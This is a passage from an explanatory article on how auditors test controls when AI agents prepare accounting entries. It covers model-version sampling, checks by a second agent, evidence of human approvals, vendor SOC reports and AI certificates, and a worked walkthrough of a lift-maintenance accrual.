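That weaker claim can be enough, because AS 2201 says a control doesn't necessarily have to operate without any deviation to be effective. People also vary, and auditors test their work with samples, so an agent that performs a control is better treated like a person than like the $50 rule. But a clerk's mistakes tend to be scattered, while a new version of a model may repeat the same mistake from its first day in use, so the auditor should sample from each version separately.

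The date of an update matters too, because the opinion on ICFR covers the controls as they stand at the end of the company's financial year. If the vendor replaces the model on 20 December and the year ends on 31 December, the auditor has less than two weeks of entries from the version in use at year end. A company that can choose when to update should wait until January, unless the old version has a serious fault.

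### Checks by a second agent

Suppose an agent prepares 3,000 entries a month and gets 60 of them (2%) wrong. A second agent that catches 90% of the errors leaves six. But if both agents use the same model and read the same converted table, the second may repeat many of the first one's misreadings. If it catches only 40% of the errors, 36 remain.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it. An agent may also accept another's wrong output because checking it isn't part of its task. COSO is more optimistic about using AI to check AI, but the method it describes compares independent models with each other, or a model with a rule-based program.

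Under AS 2201, the second agent's check counts as a control if it addresses the risk, whatever the check is called. Like any approver, the second agent needs a separate login and access to the original documents. It should also use a different model from the first agent. Models from two vendors may still share weaknesses, so the company should measure how many of the first agent's real errors the second one catches.

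Two agents also don't provide separation of duties if one administrator can edit both prompts. The administrator could tell one agent to post a false entry and the other to accept it. COSO recommends separating the ability to change an AI system's settings from the authority to approve its output.

### The evidence a human approval leaves

A record that a manager approved journal 5512 at 16:42 doesn't show what he looked at. AS 2201 ranks four ways to test a control, from weakest to strongest: asking about it, observing it, inspecting documents and performing it again. Asking is never enough by itself, so the manager's assurance that he always checks the invoice won't satisfy the auditor. She needs something he produced while checking, such as his own calculation, a marked-up invoice or a note explaining why he sent an entry back. She can then repeat some of his checks.

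The evidence the company needs about the AI depends on how the manager reviews the entries. In COSO's terms, the company relies on the AI if he approves entries using only the AI's output. The company then has to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If he matches the entries to their supporting documents himself, the company doesn't rely on the AI, and the requirements may be lighter.

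COSO's second group includes a manager who repeats only a sample of the matches, which seems too generous. If he repeats 50 of 1,200, the company still depends on the AI for the other 1,150, and the auditor should ask whether 50 was enough.

### What a vendor's reports and certificates cover

Many companies will get agents as a feature of accounting software they already use. On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on AI in financial reporting subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Management can't pass its responsibility for the financial statements and internal control to a technology vendor, according to a Chinese news report on the statement, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026).

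Hohl's deputy, Michal Dusza, had said in June that detailed rules would be hard to write while the technology was changing so fast (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He also asked whether managers knew which of their vendors' systems used AI, and what assurance they got about it. Vendors may offer four kinds of document.

| Document | What it covers | What it can tell an auditor | What it leaves open |
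|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 report | A service provider's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting | Whether those controls worked over a stated period, if the report includes tests of their operation | Whether the agent's output is reliable, unless the report has a control objective for it |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Whether the vendor controls access to its systems and changes to them | Whether an error could reach a customer's accounts |
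| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's management system for AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | That the vendor has an organised way of managing AI risks | Whether a particular agent or control works |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A standard written for AI agents, which includes security, safety and reliability | That an assessor examined the agent against that standard | Whether the agent posts this customer's entries correctly with this customer's prompts |

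The SOC 1 report is the most useful of the four for an audit of ICFR, but KPMG cautions that a standard one may not address the risks of agents. A report on accounting software might cover controls over user access and backups but omit the agent the vendor added in June. The vendor may also rent the model from another company, whose controls need a separate report. KPMG says AI certificates can help a company assess a vendor, but generally don't address the points in an accounting process where errors could arise.

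Even a good SOC 1 report may depend on the customer's own controls, such as approval of every entry above $10,000. If the company has switched that approval off, the vendor's controls may not achieve their purpose there. Under AS 2201, the auditor should check that the company's own controls are in place.

The period the report covers may not match the company's financial year either. If the report covers January to September and the vendor replaced the model in November, it gives the auditor no evidence about the version in use at the year end. She can ask for further tests at the vendor, but testing the company's own checks of the agent's output will often be easier.

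### One accrual from contract to ledger

An accrual records a cost in the month when the company receives the service, even if the bill comes later. In this invented example, a US-listed company pays a firm to maintain its lifts. The contract costs $12,000 a month plus $85 an hour for emergency visits. Signed time sheets show 64 hours of visits in November 2026, but the next bill isn't due until January. The accrual is therefore:

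12,000 + 64 × 85 = $17,440

When an agent prepares a transaction, the auditor does a walkthrough, as described in AS 2201, following the transaction from its origin to the ledger and looking for the control at each step.

| Step | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find costs without a bill | Software compares the list of active contracts with November's bills and draft accruals | The list, with a reason for every contract that has neither |
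| Read the contract and time sheets | Software compares the agent's rates with the contract register and its hours with the signed total | The result of the comparison and the version of each document |
| Calculate the amount | Ordinary software applies a fixed formula | The formula's version, the inputs and the result |
| Draft the entry | The ledger limits the agent's login to drafts for the current month in certain accounts | A log of the draft and of any attempt the ledger rejected |
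| Approve it | An accountant who can't change the agent's settings recalculates the amount from the documents | Her calculation, her login, the time and the exact version she approved |
| Post it | The ledger posts only the approved version, and only once | The journal number, and a daily count of approvals against postings |
| Review the month | The financial controller investigates any cost more than $10,000 away from the expected figure | The expected figure, the difference and the documents that explain it |
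| Check it against the bill | In January, an accountant compares the bill's charge for November with the accrual | The bill, the difference and any correction |

The posted entry increases maintenance costs and the amount owed to suppliers by $17,440. The auditor can use small tests for the formula, the login's limits and the posting rule, which are all ordinary software. She needs to sample the accountant's and controller's work. She also needs to test the agent's reading of documents repeatedly, although the comparison with the register and the signed total reduces how much depends on that reading.

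Most of these controls act on entries that exist, so a missing entry is harder to catch. COSO gives an example it calls "The Vanishing Accrual". An accounting team used AI to accrue costs based on past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model didn't detect the change and recorded no accrual. The team found the omission when it compared the month's costs with what it expected, but the omission delayed the accounts and contributed to a correction the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the accrual logic every month.

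The same thing could happen to the lift company's accrual if the agent worked from old bills instead of the contract. The accountant would have nothing to approve, and the log would show no error. The controller would probably notice a missing $17,440, because it exceeds the $10,000 limit. But if the agent missed 12 suppliers at $4,000 each, all in different categories of cost, the company would leave out $48,000 without triggering the limit. Under AS 2201, a control that makes up for a weakness in another control must be precise enough to catch a material misstatement. Here the comparison with the contract list matters more than the monthly review, but it works only if every contract is on the list.

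If both checks failed, December's books would start from the wrong balance, as they could in AccountingBench. The January bill would arrive too late to correct November's accounts, but probably in time for the annual audit, when auditors routinely search bills received after the year end for costs the company forgot to record.
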